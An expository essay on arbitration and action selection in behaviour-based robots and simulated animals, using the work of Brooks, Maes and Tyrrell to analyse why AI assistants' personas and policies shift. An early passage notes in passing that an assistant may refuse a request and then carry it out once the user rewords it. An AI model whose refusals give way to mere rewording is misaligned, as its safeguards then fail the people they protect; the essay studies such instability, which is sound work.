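# Why agents built from separate behaviours lose coherence, and what this means for stable personas in AI assistants

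## Behaviours, arbitration and personas

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. It may be a robot, an animated character or a piece of software. In the 1980s and 1990s, a number of researchers built agents out of behaviours, which are self-contained parts that each link sensing to action for one purpose, such as feeding, fleeing or exploring. An agent with several behaviours needs a way to decide which one controls it at a given moment. Researchers call this arbitration, or action selection, and it often went wrong. A robot would switch back and forth between two jobs and finish neither, or a character would change what it was doing for no apparent reason.

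Assistants that run on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, also change abruptly at times. An assistant may answer as a patient helper and, some messages later, as a different character. It may refuse a request and then carry it out when the user rewords it. The assistants resemble the old robots in this way, but they may fail for different reasons, and what helped the robots may not help them.

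### Behaviours and functions

In the mid-1980s, most researchers divided a robot's control system by function, into sensing, planning and execution systems (Gat 1998, *On Three-Layer Architectures*). Behaviour-based design divides it by behaviour instead, and the difference is clearest when both designs have the same task.

*Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) describes a robot that patrols offices. In the traditional design, a perception module merges all the sensor readings into one model of the room, including the positions of the robot, chairs and tables. A planner searches that model for a list of actions that will get the robot to the door without a collision. An execution module carries out the list and returns control to the planner if something goes wrong. In the behaviour-based design, the builder writes separate modules for going through doors, following walls and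 avoiding obstacles, and all three run at once. Connections between the modules give avoiding obstacles the highest priority, then going through doors, then following walls. This robot never makes a plan, but an observer would probably think it methodical.

A function such as vision, planning or language contributes to every task but can't complete one alone. For example, a vision module can't get a robot through a door. A behaviour does everything one task requires, including sensing and calculation, and it may need very little of either. Maes points out that obstacle avoidance might need only a single bit of information, indicating whether something is within the critical range.

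*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) sets out eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects, through wandering and exploring, to reasoning about how objects behave. Brooks built the lowest level first, debugged it thoroughly and never altered it again. Each new layer could read data from the layers below and override them. The approach was attractive because the robot worked from the first layer on, and if a higher layer produced nothing in time, the lower ones still did something sensible.

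The design gives up a shared picture of the world. Each module keeps only the information it needs, and Maes accepts that the information in different modules may be inconsistent. A door module could register a gap where an obstacle module registers a barrier, and nothing in the robot would reconcile them except whatever decides which module drives the wheels. Orderly behaviour also doesn't need to come from any particular module. Maes describes a wall-following robot by Maja Mataric in which one module steers towards the wall when the robot is too far away and another steers away when it is too close. The robot follows the wall through the interaction of these modules, although neither does so alone. Coherence that emerges this way can also fail to emerge.

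### One body, several claims on it

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) write in *The basal ganglia* that a selection problem arises whenever two or more systems seek the same limited resource at the same time. For an animal or a robot, that resource is the body. The parts that detect food have to share one set of legs with the parts that detect danger.

Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, imagines a hungry, thirsty zebra that can see a predator nearby. It could graze, walk to the water hole or stand still to avoid detection, but these actions make incompatible demands on the same muscles. Tyrrell argues that without arbitration, an agent would attempt many actions at once and send chaotic commands to its muscles or motors.

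The conflict between behaviours can be partial. Redgrave and colleagues observe that most people can walk and chew gum, but that some physically compatible actions, such as walking forwards while looking backwards, are still a bad combination. Priorities also change with circumstances. Brooks (1986) describes a robot that is inspecting railway track when it hears a train. Getting off the track suddenly matters far more than inspecting the next ten ties, but the robot must still keep its balance on the way, so it can't simply pick the most urgent goal and switch everything else off. Bryson's (2001) definition of a complex agent, in *Intelligence by Design*, includes having to arbitrate between potentially conflicting goals or behaviours.

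The arbiter may be a separate component, a fixed ranking, or the joint effect of behaviours that strengthen and weaken one another. Brooks's *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* sets three requirements for any arbiter.

The first is coherence, which means that the agent's actions and goals should appear consistent to an observer. Brooks names two ways an agent can fail at this. It may switch rapidly between inconsistent behaviours, which is known as dithering. Redgrave and colleagues explain dithering with the example of an animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty. It starts to eat, but once its hunger drops just below its thirst, it leaves to drink, and once its thirst drops below its hunger, it returns to eating. The standard remedy is persistence, a bias towards continuing the current behaviour. The agent may also run two behaviours at once that interfere with each other until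 neither works. This could happen on Attila, the six-legged robot that Brooks describes, because the behaviour that keeps its body level uses the same motors as the behaviours that turn it over after a fall.

Salience, the second demand, means that the active behaviour should suit the situation. A robot should recharge when its batteries are low and not when they are full. (Redgrave and colleagues use the same word for the strength of a single behaviour's claim on the body, which is a related idea but a different one.)

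Adequacy means that, over the long run, the agent achieves what its designer built it for. A floor-cleaning robot should end up with a clean floor, whatever else it has to do along the way. Maes treats this as a modest standard. The office robot meets this standard if it finds the charger before its battery dies and still watches the offices well enough, even if its routes are poor.

An agent can meet some of these demands and fail others. A robot that sweeps the same square metre all day is coherent but leaves the rest of the floor unswept. A robot that recharges promptly and moves smoothly but never cleans the floor is coherent and responsive but doesn't do its job. The demands also conflict, because a strong bias towards the current behaviour prevents dithering but delays the response to the train. Only coherence depends on how the behaviour looks to an observer, which matters for chat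 assistants because their users see the text but not the process that produced it.

### From predicting text to playing the Assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, developers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text by many different authors. This produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what good prediction requires with a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. The same is true of speeches, forum arguments and interviews, so a base model can produce text in the manner of a vast number of characters.

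A persona is the character a language model speaks and acts as, including its name, traits and manner. It is different from the model that produces it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, compares a persona to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss although he isn't real.

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. Someone formats a document as a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant", writes a request in the human's part, and has the model predict the Assistant's reply. Marks and colleagues mention an early version from 2021, in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations before the request to establish that the Assistant was helpful.

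Developers then adjust the model itself, in a stage called post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. With Claude 3, Anthropic added character training, which the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes as aiming at traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Post-training produces the default Assistant, the helpful persona that a model adopts when nobody has told it to be anything else. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models to this persona only loosely.

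The company or developer that deploys a model can change its persona without further training by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and is trained to prioritise. The prompt might supply a name, a tone, a job and a list of forbidden subjects. Lu and colleagues used system prompts to put models into 275 different roles, and had another model sort the answers by how fully each role had been adopted. Some answers were fully in the role and never mentioned being an AI. Others showed traits of the role while still identifying as an AI, and some ignored the role altogether. When the role was close to the default, such as lawyer, the model usually offered legal advice while describing itself as a language model. A persona can evidently be partly present, whereas Attila's sleep behaviour, which shuts down every motor, has no obvious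 partial form.

System prompts and users can ask for incompatible things, so developers also write rules of precedence. The February version of OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, puts platform rules at the top, where neither developers nor users can override them. If two principles at that level conflict, the model should default to inaction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking a chain of command. As written, it is much like the fixed priorities in Maes's office robot. But a robot builder could wire the priorities in, whereas a model has to learn them, and writing them down doesn't prove that it has learned them.

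### Who speaks and what it will do

A model's persona is the character who speaks, and its policy here means what the model will do, such as whether it refuses a request or reveals a secret. Either can change without the other. An assistant playing a pirate can still refuse, in a pirate's voice, to give bomb-making instructions. The default Assistant can refuse a request one day and grant it the next with no change of name or tone.

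There is some evidence that a behaviour can persist without the Assistant persona in real models. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document headed as instructions for making anthrax, with no dialogue and no Assistant in it. The model always changed the subject, so it withheld the material even when it wasn't writing as the Assistant. One possible explanation is that training can install something like a content filter, which acts on whatever the model writes, in any character's voice. Marks and colleagues discuss that kind of change as one that adds no new agent to the system.

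The distinction affects what counts as a failure. A shopping assistant that changes its name halfway through a conversation puzzles the customer, but one that keeps its name and abandons its rule against disclosing other people's orders does more damage, even though the conversation may read smoothly. Some abrupt changes are correct. An assistant telling a child a pirate story should drop the accent at once if the child mentions swallowing pills. By Brooks's standards, this abrupt change is salience, and a smoother transition would be a fault.

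### What would make the analogy real

Marks and colleagues report an exchange in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its reasoning before answering, it agreed that the sum was right. But it began its answer by calling the sum incorrect, then called it correct, apologised, and confirmed that it was true.

This closely resembles dithering, but the cause appears to be different. Marks and colleagues attribute the flip to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes/no questions about simple arithmetic, which clashes with the picture of the Assistant as knowledgeable. The hungry and thirsty animal switches because eating reduces its hunger, whereas calling a sum incorrect doesn't reduce anything comparable. The old remedy, a bias towards continuing, would have helped if it had held the model to the conclusion of its reasoning, but it would have locked in the mistake if it had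 taken effect one word into the answer.

A real analogy between robots and assistants therefore requires their faults to share a cause or a remedy, not just look similar. The cause is shared if the same kind of arrangement produces the fault in both, and the remedy is shared if a specific change that reduced the fault in one also reduces it in the other. "Train it better" doesn't count as a shared remedy, because it would help almost anything.

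Research on animals offers an example of a resemblance with a proposed cause. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, select among competing actions. In *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (2006), Prescott, Gonzalez and colleagues used a computer model of those structures to control a robot. When several strong alternatives competed at once, the robot's behaviour broke down in ways that resembled animals in conflict. The researchers had modelled the controller on the animal, so the resemblance is hardly a coincidence. But they can alter the circuit and see whether the breakdown changes, a test that isn't available when a resemblance has no proposed cause.

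The case for a shared cause starts from the fact that a language model also has only one output, a single stream of text, so two personas cannot both produce the next word. An argument against it is that nobody wrote the personas as separate modules. They come from one trained network and work from the same conversation, so they have more in common than the door module and the obstacle module did.

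A language model could have competing tendencies and an arbiter that nobody can identify. Redgrave and colleagues describe nervous systems in which switching arises from the dynamics of the whole circuit, with no component dedicated to selection, and Maes built networks that work the same way. It is also possible that a language model has neither competing tendencies nor an arbiter.

Different kinds of evidence support different claims. For agents built from separate behaviours, analysis of a design can show why a particular arbitration scheme should produce a particular fault, and simulations can measure how much the fault harms an agent's performance in an invented world. Case studies of robots and animated characters describe how agents that people built behaved and how observers interpreted them. For language models, experiments on conversations can establish that a persona or policy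 changed, and after what, but many different mechanisms could produce the same transcript. Measurements of a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, get closer to the cause. Failures in deployed assistants prove that the problem reaches users, but usually too many things change at once to isolate a reason. Trials of remedies test whether techniques from the older agents also work in assistants. If a persistence bias made a chatbot more stable, that would be a good reason to borrow the technique, but it wouldn't settle whether the chatbot contains anything like rival behaviours.

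## How arbitration schemes work and the failures each one predicts

When an agent has only two or three behaviours, you can work through its arbitration scheme on paper and see where it will go wrong, but larger agents are much harder to predict. Brooks, in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, admits that robot builders had no analytic tools for predicting which conflicts would arise when they combined behaviours, and didn't know how well their schemes would scale. The small cases are still useful because they show which rule produces each fault.

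Scheutz and Andronache's *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems* divides arbitration schemes into two families. In a competitive scheme, one behaviour wins control. A cooperative scheme merges the output of several behaviours before it reaches the motors. Fixed priorities, drives and Maes's networks are competitive, while voting and free-flow hierarchies are cooperative.

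### Fixed priority

Brooks's layered design, the subsumption architecture, ranks the behaviours in advance. When several behaviours have commands to send, the command from the highest-ranked one gets through. The rule doesn't compare how strongly the situation calls for each behaviour.

The wiring determines how the layers are ranked. Modules send each other messages along wires, and a higher layer can attach an extra wire to a lower one. If the extra wire ends at a module's input, its message replaces the ordinary message, which Brooks calls suppression. If it ends at an output, it blocks the ordinary message without replacing it, which he calls inhibition. Either effect lasts for a time that the builder writes into the connection. In an example from *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, a module that steers around obstacles suppresses the commands going to the module that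 turns the robot, with the time set to 20.0.

*Control Arbitration* (O'Reilly, 2005), a lecture for robotics students at MIT, explains that a behaviour keeps sending its command for as long as something triggers it. After each command from a higher behaviour, the connection blocks messages from lower ones, whatever they contain, until the timer runs out. Builders found suitable times by experiment.

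A short timer produces dithering, and a long one produces carry-over, in which a behaviour that has finished still affects what happens next. Suppose the higher behaviour sends a command every 10 units. With a timer of 6, the lower behaviour gets through for 4 units in every 10, and the wheels receive commands from each behaviour in turn. With a timer of 20, the lower behaviour stays blocked throughout, and for another 20 units after the last command. If the higher behaviour sends its commands at irregular intervals, there may be no good setting. O'Reilly describes a common alternative in which each behaviour raises a flag while it is active and the arbiter selects the highest-ranked behaviour with a raised flag, so commands don't need to be repeated.

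Brooks's robot also had a Turn module that discarded every new heading from the time it began a movement until the robot had finished turning and rolling forward. A separate module could still halt the roll if an obstacle appeared straight ahead, but a better route that arrived during the movement was lost.

Fixed ranking can leave low-ranked behaviours with little time in control. If three higher-ranked behaviours are each active half the time, independently of one another, the fourth gets control only an eighth of the time, no matter how urgent its job has become or how long it has waited.

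A builder can let the ranking change with circumstances, so that recharging moves above wandering as the battery runs down. O'Reilly warns that this makes it hard to tell from the code what the robot will do. Two behaviours may end up with the same priority, and some conditions can reorder the priorities in an endless cycle. The lecture quotes the roboticist Joseph Jones's view that a fixed ranking is almost always enough if the builder has divided up the problem well, but adds that priorities are hard to set in larger systems.

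Even a system of ranked layers may combine influences inside a single module. Brooks's obstacle-avoiding module modelled the goal as an attracting force and each obstacle as a repelling force, and added the forces. Sonar errors sometimes placed the goal behind a wall. The robot would then drive toward the wall until the forces nearly cancelled. The remaining movement was too small to act on, so the module issued no heading and the robot stopped. The design did not prevent these stalls, but the robot could recover from them because another module monitored it for idleness and started a search for a new corridor.

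### The strongest drive wins

A fixed ranking takes no account of how hungry an agent is. Drive theories, which Tyrrell associates mainly with the psychologist Clark Hull, give every behaviour i an activation aᵢ, a number that rises with the need for that behaviour. The winner-take-all rule is then:

choose the behaviour i with the largest aᵢ

The theory leaves open how to combine hunger, the sight of food and other stimuli into one number, and how to choose an action once a drive has won. But the rule is precise enough to show how dithering happens.

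Suppose an agent's hunger and thirst each rise by 1 per step, except that a step of eating lowers hunger by 4 and a step of drinking lowers thirst by 4. Neither can fall below zero. Food and water are five steps apart. The agent starts at the food with hunger 20 and thirst 19, and it always acts on whichever need is larger.

| Steps taken | What has just happened | Hunger | Thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
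| 0 | Start, at the food | 20 | 19 |
| 1 | Ate once | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | Walked to the water | 21 | 25 |
| 7 | Drank once | 22 | 21 |
| 12 | Walked back to the food | 27 | 26 |

The agent has spent ten of its twelve steps walking. Each need fell by 4 and rose by 11, so both grow by 7 with every round trip.

The agent should have stayed at least four steps at each place to bring both needs down. If it spends n steps eating and n steps drinking, a round trip takes 2n + 10 steps. Over that trip, each need falls by 4n and rises by n + 10, so it comes down overall only if n is more than 10/3.

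Persistence keeps the agent in place for longer by adding a bonus b to the behaviour that is already running:

choose the behaviour i with the largest aᵢ + b·rᵢ

Here rᵢ is 1 for the running behaviour and 0 for the others, and a tie leaves the running behaviour in control. With a bonus of 15, the agent eats for four steps and leaves with hunger 4 and thirst 23. It reaches the water with hunger 9 and thirst 28, drinks for seven steps until its thirst is zero, and gets back to the food with hunger 21 and thirst 5. Neither need exceeds 28, and the later peaks are only 21.

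A much smaller bonus would have worked, but only above a threshold. With a bonus of 6, the agent settles into visits of four steps, and both needs fall by 2 on each round trip. With a bonus of 5, it settles into visits of three steps and both needs rise by 1 on each round trip, so it would still die from dithering, only more slowly.

Too large a bonus causes the opposite problem. With a bonus of 40, the agent is no longer hungry after five steps but stays at the food for another seventeen, because its thirst has to exceed 40 before drinking can take over. By the time it reaches the water, its thirst is 46. The bonus can also keep the agent eating when another behaviour is much more urgent. If a predator raises the activation of fleeing to 30, an agent that is eating with hunger 20 and a bonus of 15 keeps eating, because its total of 35 is higher.

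Tyrrell discusses another remedy for dithering, in which seeing food or water increases the activation of feeding or drinking, and increases it more the closer the food or water is. An agent at the food then stays there for a while after its thirst has overtaken its hunger. This increase depends on where the agent is and what it perceives, so it disappears if somebody takes the food away, whereas a bonus for what the agent was just doing would remain.

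The circuit that selects a behaviour can also make it persist. In a design by Ludlow that Tyrrell describes, two neurons stand for two behaviours, and each inhibits the other through a connection of weight w. In its simplest form, a running behaviour with input a₁ subtracts w × a₁ from its rival, so the rival takes over only when its input a₂ is larger than w × a₁. If w is 1.5 and the agent is eating with a hunger of 20, drinking takes over only when thirst exceeds 30, but at a hunger of 4 it takes over when thirst exceeds 6. The protection shrinks as the agent satisfies the need, so an agent of this kind wouldn't stand at the food for seventeen steps with no appetite.

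None of these changes helps a need that never becomes large. If an animal's urge to clean its fur never exceeds 10, and its hunger or thirst is always above that, it never cleans itself. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed a model that avoids this by treating motivation like water filling a reservoir. Even a constant need keeps adding water, and the pressure builds until it triggers the behaviour. Eventually, this may happen without any suitable object. Tyrrell cites real cases, such as cats that stalk empty space after a long time without anything to hunt, and fighting fish that display at nothing when they have had no rivals. A mechanism that prevents neglect can therefore produce changes in behaviour that an observer can't explain from the surroundings.

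### Spreading activation

Maes's mechanism uses a network of fairly specific behaviours, such as approaching food or drinking water, instead of a ranking or a contest between whole drives. Tyrrell calls these behaviours nodes. Each node has separate lists of its preconditions, the conditions it tends to make true, and the conditions it tends to make false. For example, drinking requires water within reach, which approaching water tends to bring about.

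The lists determine how the nodes affect one another. A node with an unmet precondition sends activation back to any node that could meet it. A node that is ready to run sends activation forward to nodes that it would make possible. And a node inhibits any other node that would undo one of its preconditions. At each time step, the network goes through the following procedure:

1. Sensors add activation to the nodes whose preconditions are true. Current goals add activation to nodes that would achieve them, and protected goals take activation away from nodes that would undo them.
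2. Activation spreads along the links between nodes.
3. Among the nodes that have all their preconditions met and an activation above a global threshold, the one with the highest activation runs.
4. If no node qualifies, the threshold drops by 10% and the cycle repeats.

After a node has run, its activation returns to zero, and the network rescales the others to keep the average constant.

When a thirsty agent is some distance from water, its drinking behaviour can't run but still receives activation from thirst. Some of that activation passes back to the behaviour of approaching water, which can run. The agent walks to the water and drinks, though nobody wrote a plan containing those two steps. A plain drive model has no comparable way to get from a need to the preparatory action.

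Several faults also seem likely under this procedure. Nodes that didn't run keep activation from earlier steps, so the next choice depends partly on a situation that may have passed. The node that did run has to build up its lead again from zero. This reset suits a single act such as picking something up, but it makes the agent less likely to persist in grazing, which takes many steps. The sensors can't make up for this in the way Tyrrell suggests for drives, because they detect only whether a condition is true or false, so the pull of food can't grow gradually as the agent approaches it.

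Adding a behaviour can disturb the ones already there. When a condition is true, each behaviour that requires it receives an activation of φ/(N × M), where φ is the weight on sensor input, N is the number of behaviours that share the precondition, and M is the number of preconditions the receiving behaviour has. If four behaviours require that no predator is nearby and a builder adds another with the same requirement, the original four each lose 20% of the activation they got from that condition.

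The network also has five global settings, and changing one to fix a particular contest affects every other contest. O'Reilly describes the scheme as hard to design but easy to run. Tyrrell (1994), in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*, tested it in a simulated environment, found deficiencies in its operation, and traced them to the way it computes.

### Voting and free flow

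A competitive scheme asks which behaviour should be in control. Voting asks which action would be best, given the preferences of all the behaviours. Julio Rosenblatt's Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, or DAMN, does this for vehicles. Its arbiter generates a set of movements that the vehicle could make in the next short period. Behaviours such as avoiding obstacles and heading for a goal each give every candidate a score. Another component can give some behaviours more weight than others in particular circumstances. If pᵢ(k) is behaviour i's preference for action k, and wᵢ is its weight, the rule is:

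choose the action k with the largest Σᵢ wᵢ·pᵢ(k)

A free-flow hierarchy applies the same idea to behaviours arranged in levels. Older hierarchies, such as those of the ethologists Niko Tinbergen and Gerard Baerends, made a decision at each level. The animal would first settle on feeding rather than escaping, for example, and then choose among ways of feeding. In the scheme of Rosenblatt and David Payton, which Tyrrell adapted for simulated animals, every node stays active and passes positive or negative preferences to the nodes below. Competition takes place only at the bottom, among actions that the body can't perform together. Rosenblatt and Payton left the method of combining preferences open, and the simplest choice is to add them:

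choose the action k with the largest Σᵢ pᵢ(k)

Suppose that an agent can go south or west. There is slightly better food to the south, but also a hazard.

| | South | West |
|---|---|---|
| Finding food | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Avoiding hazards | −0.7 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If finding food wins control outright, the agent goes south and walks into danger for an advantage of 0.1. The sums choose west.

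Giving control to hazard avoidance wouldn't be much better. It scores west at 0 and would presumably score standing still the same, so it offers no reason to go and eat. Tyrrell distinguishes needs that call for certain actions, such as feeding, from needs that only rule some actions out, such as avoiding hazards. A winner-take-all scheme handles the second kind badly, because ruling actions out is useful only when another behaviour also influences the choice. Needs also differ in how they take up an animal's time, and *Defining the Action Selection Problem* argues that a mechanism has to cope with the full range of needs.

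In another of Tyrrell's examples, a hungry and thirsty animal has good food to the west, valued at 0.8, and both food and water to the east, valued at 0.6 each. If those values are used directly as preferences, hunger alone sends the animal west. Adding the preferences for each direction gives 0.8 for west and 1.2 for east, so the animal goes east, where the food is poorer but it can also drink.

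However, free flow does not prevent dithering. In the earlier example, eating served only hunger and walking to the water served only thirst, so each sum would have a single term and the agent would repeat the same twelve-step loop. Summing changes the outcome only when an action is relevant to more than one behaviour.

Addition also requires every behaviour to score actions on the same scale. If the builder of the hazard module had used numbers a tenth of the size, it would have scored south at −0.07. The sum for south would then be 0.83, and the agent would walk into the hazard. *Critical Analysis of Programming in Societies of Behaviors* (Cudhea, 1986) compares four early robot programming systems and calls it "amazingly difficult" to find a common frame of reference and then get the trade-offs right.

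Testing each added behaviour separately can miss their combined effect. If a minor behaviour adds 0.3 to south and nothing to west in the original table, south rises to 0.5 and the agent still goes west. With three such behaviours, south rises to 1.1 and the agent goes south.

Voting on candidate actions is safer than adding up the commands. Scheutz and Andronache describe an agent that can move down or left, but not diagonally, because an obstacle is in the way. If the agent adds the two movements, it tries to move diagonally and gets stuck. They also describe the opposite case, in which obstacles block both straight movements and only the diagonal is open, so an agent that obeys one behaviour at a time can't get through. An arbiter that scores the diagonal as a separate candidate can handle both cases, provided some behaviour detects whether the diagonal is clear.

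Cudhea reports a further objection to voting from Leslie Kaelbling, who designed one of the four systems. A simple vote-counter has no information about the situation, so each behaviour has to calculate how relevant its own suggestion is compared with the others. Every behaviour then needs information about the context in which it runs, which makes the behaviours harder to build separately. Kaelbling preferred to put this information in a tree of mediators, each combining a few behaviours or the output of other mediators.

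The tree reduces the number of pairs to check. Sixteen behaviours in a flat arrangement form 120 pairs that might conflict. In four groups of four, with a mediator for each group and one at the top, each of the five mediators checks only six pairs, for a total of 30. However, if a group's mediator sends up only its highest-ranked action, the top mediator can't consider the others. In the hazard example, a feeding group would send up only "south", so the top mediator couldn't choose west, where the food is almost as good.

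### Clean switching and combined preferences

*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024) gives opposing criteria for a good selector. Other things being equal, the behaviour with the strongest support should win, and even a slight lead should produce a quick and decisive win. Only one behaviour should act at a time, without distortion from the losing behaviours, and the selected behaviour should persist.

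The researchers turned these criteria into measurements on a robot that collected cylinders as a stand-in for food. Each behaviour i has a gating signal eᵢ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its motor commands before the robot adds them all together. They count a behaviour as fully selected at 0.95 or above and unselected below 0.05, with partial selection in between. If the winner's signal is e_w and all the signals add up to E, the distortion is:

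d = 2(E − e_w)/E

When the winning behaviour has a signal of 1 and the rest have 0, the distortion is 0. It rises to 0.33 if one losing behaviour has a signal of 0.2, and reaches 1 when two behaviours are fully selected.

The robot's controller imitated the basal ganglia, and the researchers varied a setting that represented its dopamine level. When they raised it, losing behaviours could leak into the robot's movements, and it could switch between behaviours more often. When they lowered it, the robot slowed down and eventually couldn't start moving. Extreme settings in either direction sometimes disrupted the timing of switches so badly that the robot got stuck in what they call a behavioural trap. Changing this one setting produced several of the faults that other designs show separately.

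By these criteria, the agent that goes west to avoid the hazard is faulty, because finding food has the strongest claim and another behaviour has changed the agent's direction. Whether that is really a fault depends on the behaviours. A robot picking up a cylinder needs to finish the movement without any wall-following mixed in. A robot crossing a room can change direction slightly without much harm, and hazard avoidance is useful because it changes the course set by other behaviours.

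Persistence is also harder to add to a scheme that sums preferences. The bonus goes to the behaviour in control, but in a free-flow hierarchy no single behaviour is in control. A builder could give the bonus to the most recent action instead, so that an agent walking west tends to keep walking west. But a trip to the water may need several turns, and the bonus would work against each one. The system needs some record that the agent is going to the water. According to *Action Selection, Control State and Reactive, Behavior-Based AI* (1996), keeping such decisions over time makes behaviour more coherent and leaves fewer combinations to consider, but slows reactions. Bryson defends structured control on similar lines in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, with experiments in Tyrrell's simulated environment.

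A close contest may end with neither competitor in control. Cudhea cites Marvin Minsky's principle of non-compromise, under which strong competition between two ways of satisfying a goal weakens that goal against other goals. After a long conflict between moving left and moving right, the agent might make a panic jump. Brooks notes that ethologists have observed something similar in animals, called displacement activity. An animal with two appropriate but conflicting things to do does a third that suits neither. Such a change may break a deadlock, but an observer would struggle to explain it.

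Scheutz and Andronache use both kinds of scheme and switch between them. Ordinary behaviours can merge their commands, while an alarm can interrupt all of them and take over the body in an emergency. Switching in this way improved performance on a variety of tasks in their simulations and robot experiments. But something has to decide when to switch, and that decision can go wrong in the same ways. For example, an alarm with a single threshold could turn on and off repeatedly when the level of danger stays close to that threshold, unless the alarm has some persistence.

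### Failures to look for

The rules above predict eight failures. Each has a counterpart that could appear in a conversation with an assistant.

| Failure | Arrangement that predicts it | Possible sign in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dithering | Nearly equal claims, with too little persistence | It alternates between two personas or policies and completes neither task |
| Uninterruptible behaviour | Too large a bonus, or a module that discards new commands | It stays in a playful role after the user reports an emergency |
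| Neglected low-priority goals | A fixed ranking, or a need that never becomes the largest | It drops a standing instruction whenever other instructions are active |
| Interference between active behaviours | Partial selection, or commands that cancel | One answer mixes two characters or works against itself |
| Lost compromises | A winner chosen before the scheme compares actions | It refuses or complies completely when a partial answer would meet both demands |
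| Carry-over | Timers or activation left from an earlier state | Traits of the old persona remain after a requested change |
| Unexplained change | Hidden build-up, changing priorities or a deadlock | Its manner or policy changes with no apparent reason in the conversation |
| Interactions that multiply | Shared activation, summed scores or a growing ranking | A new instruction changes its response to an apparently unrelated one |

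## Comparisons of arbitration schemes in simulated worlds

Working through two needs on paper can show that a rule produces a fault, but not how much the fault harms an agent with a dozen needs. To find out, Tyrrell built a simulated world and ran five arbitration schemes in it.

### An animal with thirteen problems

The program scatters food, water, vegetation, cliffs and other features at random over a 25-by-25 grid. The animal is a solitary male that lives for at most ten days, each 500 time steps long. It has to eat, drink, keep clean and keep its temperature within limits. It has to watch for and escape predators, stay near cover, and avoid cliffs, the edge of the world and animals that might injure it. It must also find mates, keep track of where it is, and sleep in its den at night, when it can't see.

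At every step, the animal takes one of 35 actions, such as moving north, looking around or freezing. It can't perceive anything more than three squares away, and it often misperceives what is nearer. The score is the number of times it mates before it dies, which Tyrrell calls its genetic fitness. Food and safety affect the score only by keeping the animal alive to mate.

Even a good arbitration scheme has to leave some of the simulated animal's needs partly unmet, because there isn't enough time for all of them. Tyrrell measured how much of the animal's time each problem needs, and survival alone needed at least 109% of it. With a drive-based scheme, the animal mated most when it spent about 14% of its time on reproduction, which left 86% for everything else.

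Tyrrell also made three altered versions of the world, in case a result depended on one set of assumptions. The first changed how vegetation, the time of day and the animal's own actions affect what it perceives. The second tripled the variance of the errors in the animal's sense of its own movement and shrank its memory for places. In the third, actions failed more often and had different effects on the animal's energy, temperature and visibility to predators. Each scheme ran for about 1,650 lives in each of the four versions, including the original, or about 6,600 in all.

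| Scheme | Standard | Altered perception | Altered navigation | Altered movement | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton (free flow) | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 | 6.63 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 | 6.26 |
| Rigid hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 | 5.96 |
| Lorenz | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
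| Maes | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For most schemes, the spread between lives was about as large as the average. Some animals started in a world with little water near the den, or met a predator early, and died before they could mate. A single life is therefore weak evidence about a scheme. The averages are much steadier, and Tyrrell calculates a probability above 99% that the free-flow scheme did better than drives in this world.

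But the size of its lead depends heavily on the version. More than half of its advantage over drives comes from the version with altered movement. With altered perception, it beat the rigid hierarchy by only 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Tyrrell regards the ranking as fairly weak evidence because some schemes may have had better settings than others. Some schemes had several hundred settings. An attempt to optimise them with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new settings from the most successful ones, failed because the scores were too noisy and the best value of each setting depended on the others. Tyrrell instead tuned them by hand, spending about the same time on each scheme. He compares the simulated world to a canary in a coal mine, because it warns of problems that then have to be investigated. The more reliable results are the faults that he could trace to a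 particular feature of a design.

### Where the faults came from

The first version of the drive scheme calculated the drive to drink from the animal's lack of water alone. The animal walked past good food and water unless the matching need was its largest. It dithered, and it often broke off sequences such as approaching, courting and mating, because the drive didn't get stronger as the animal came closer to finishing.

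Tyrrell fixed this by adding what the animal could see or remember:

drive to drink = 0.95 × (water deficit + water deficit × water stimulus)

With a deficit of 0.4, the drive is 0.38 when no water is in sight or memory and 0.76 when the water stimulus is at full strength. An animal that isn't thirsty has a drive of zero even at a pool, and a very thirsty one still searches when it can't see any water. After similar changes to feeding, warming up, cooling down and reproduction, the dithering stopped.

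The ethologist David McFarland had predicted that low-priority activities such as grooming would never be chosen when drives compete for control. They were chosen in Tyrrell's simulation because he had adjusted the strengths of the drives until each one controlled the agent about as often as it should. This suggests that tuning can fix such neglect, at least when a designer can watch the agent and knows how often each behaviour should run.

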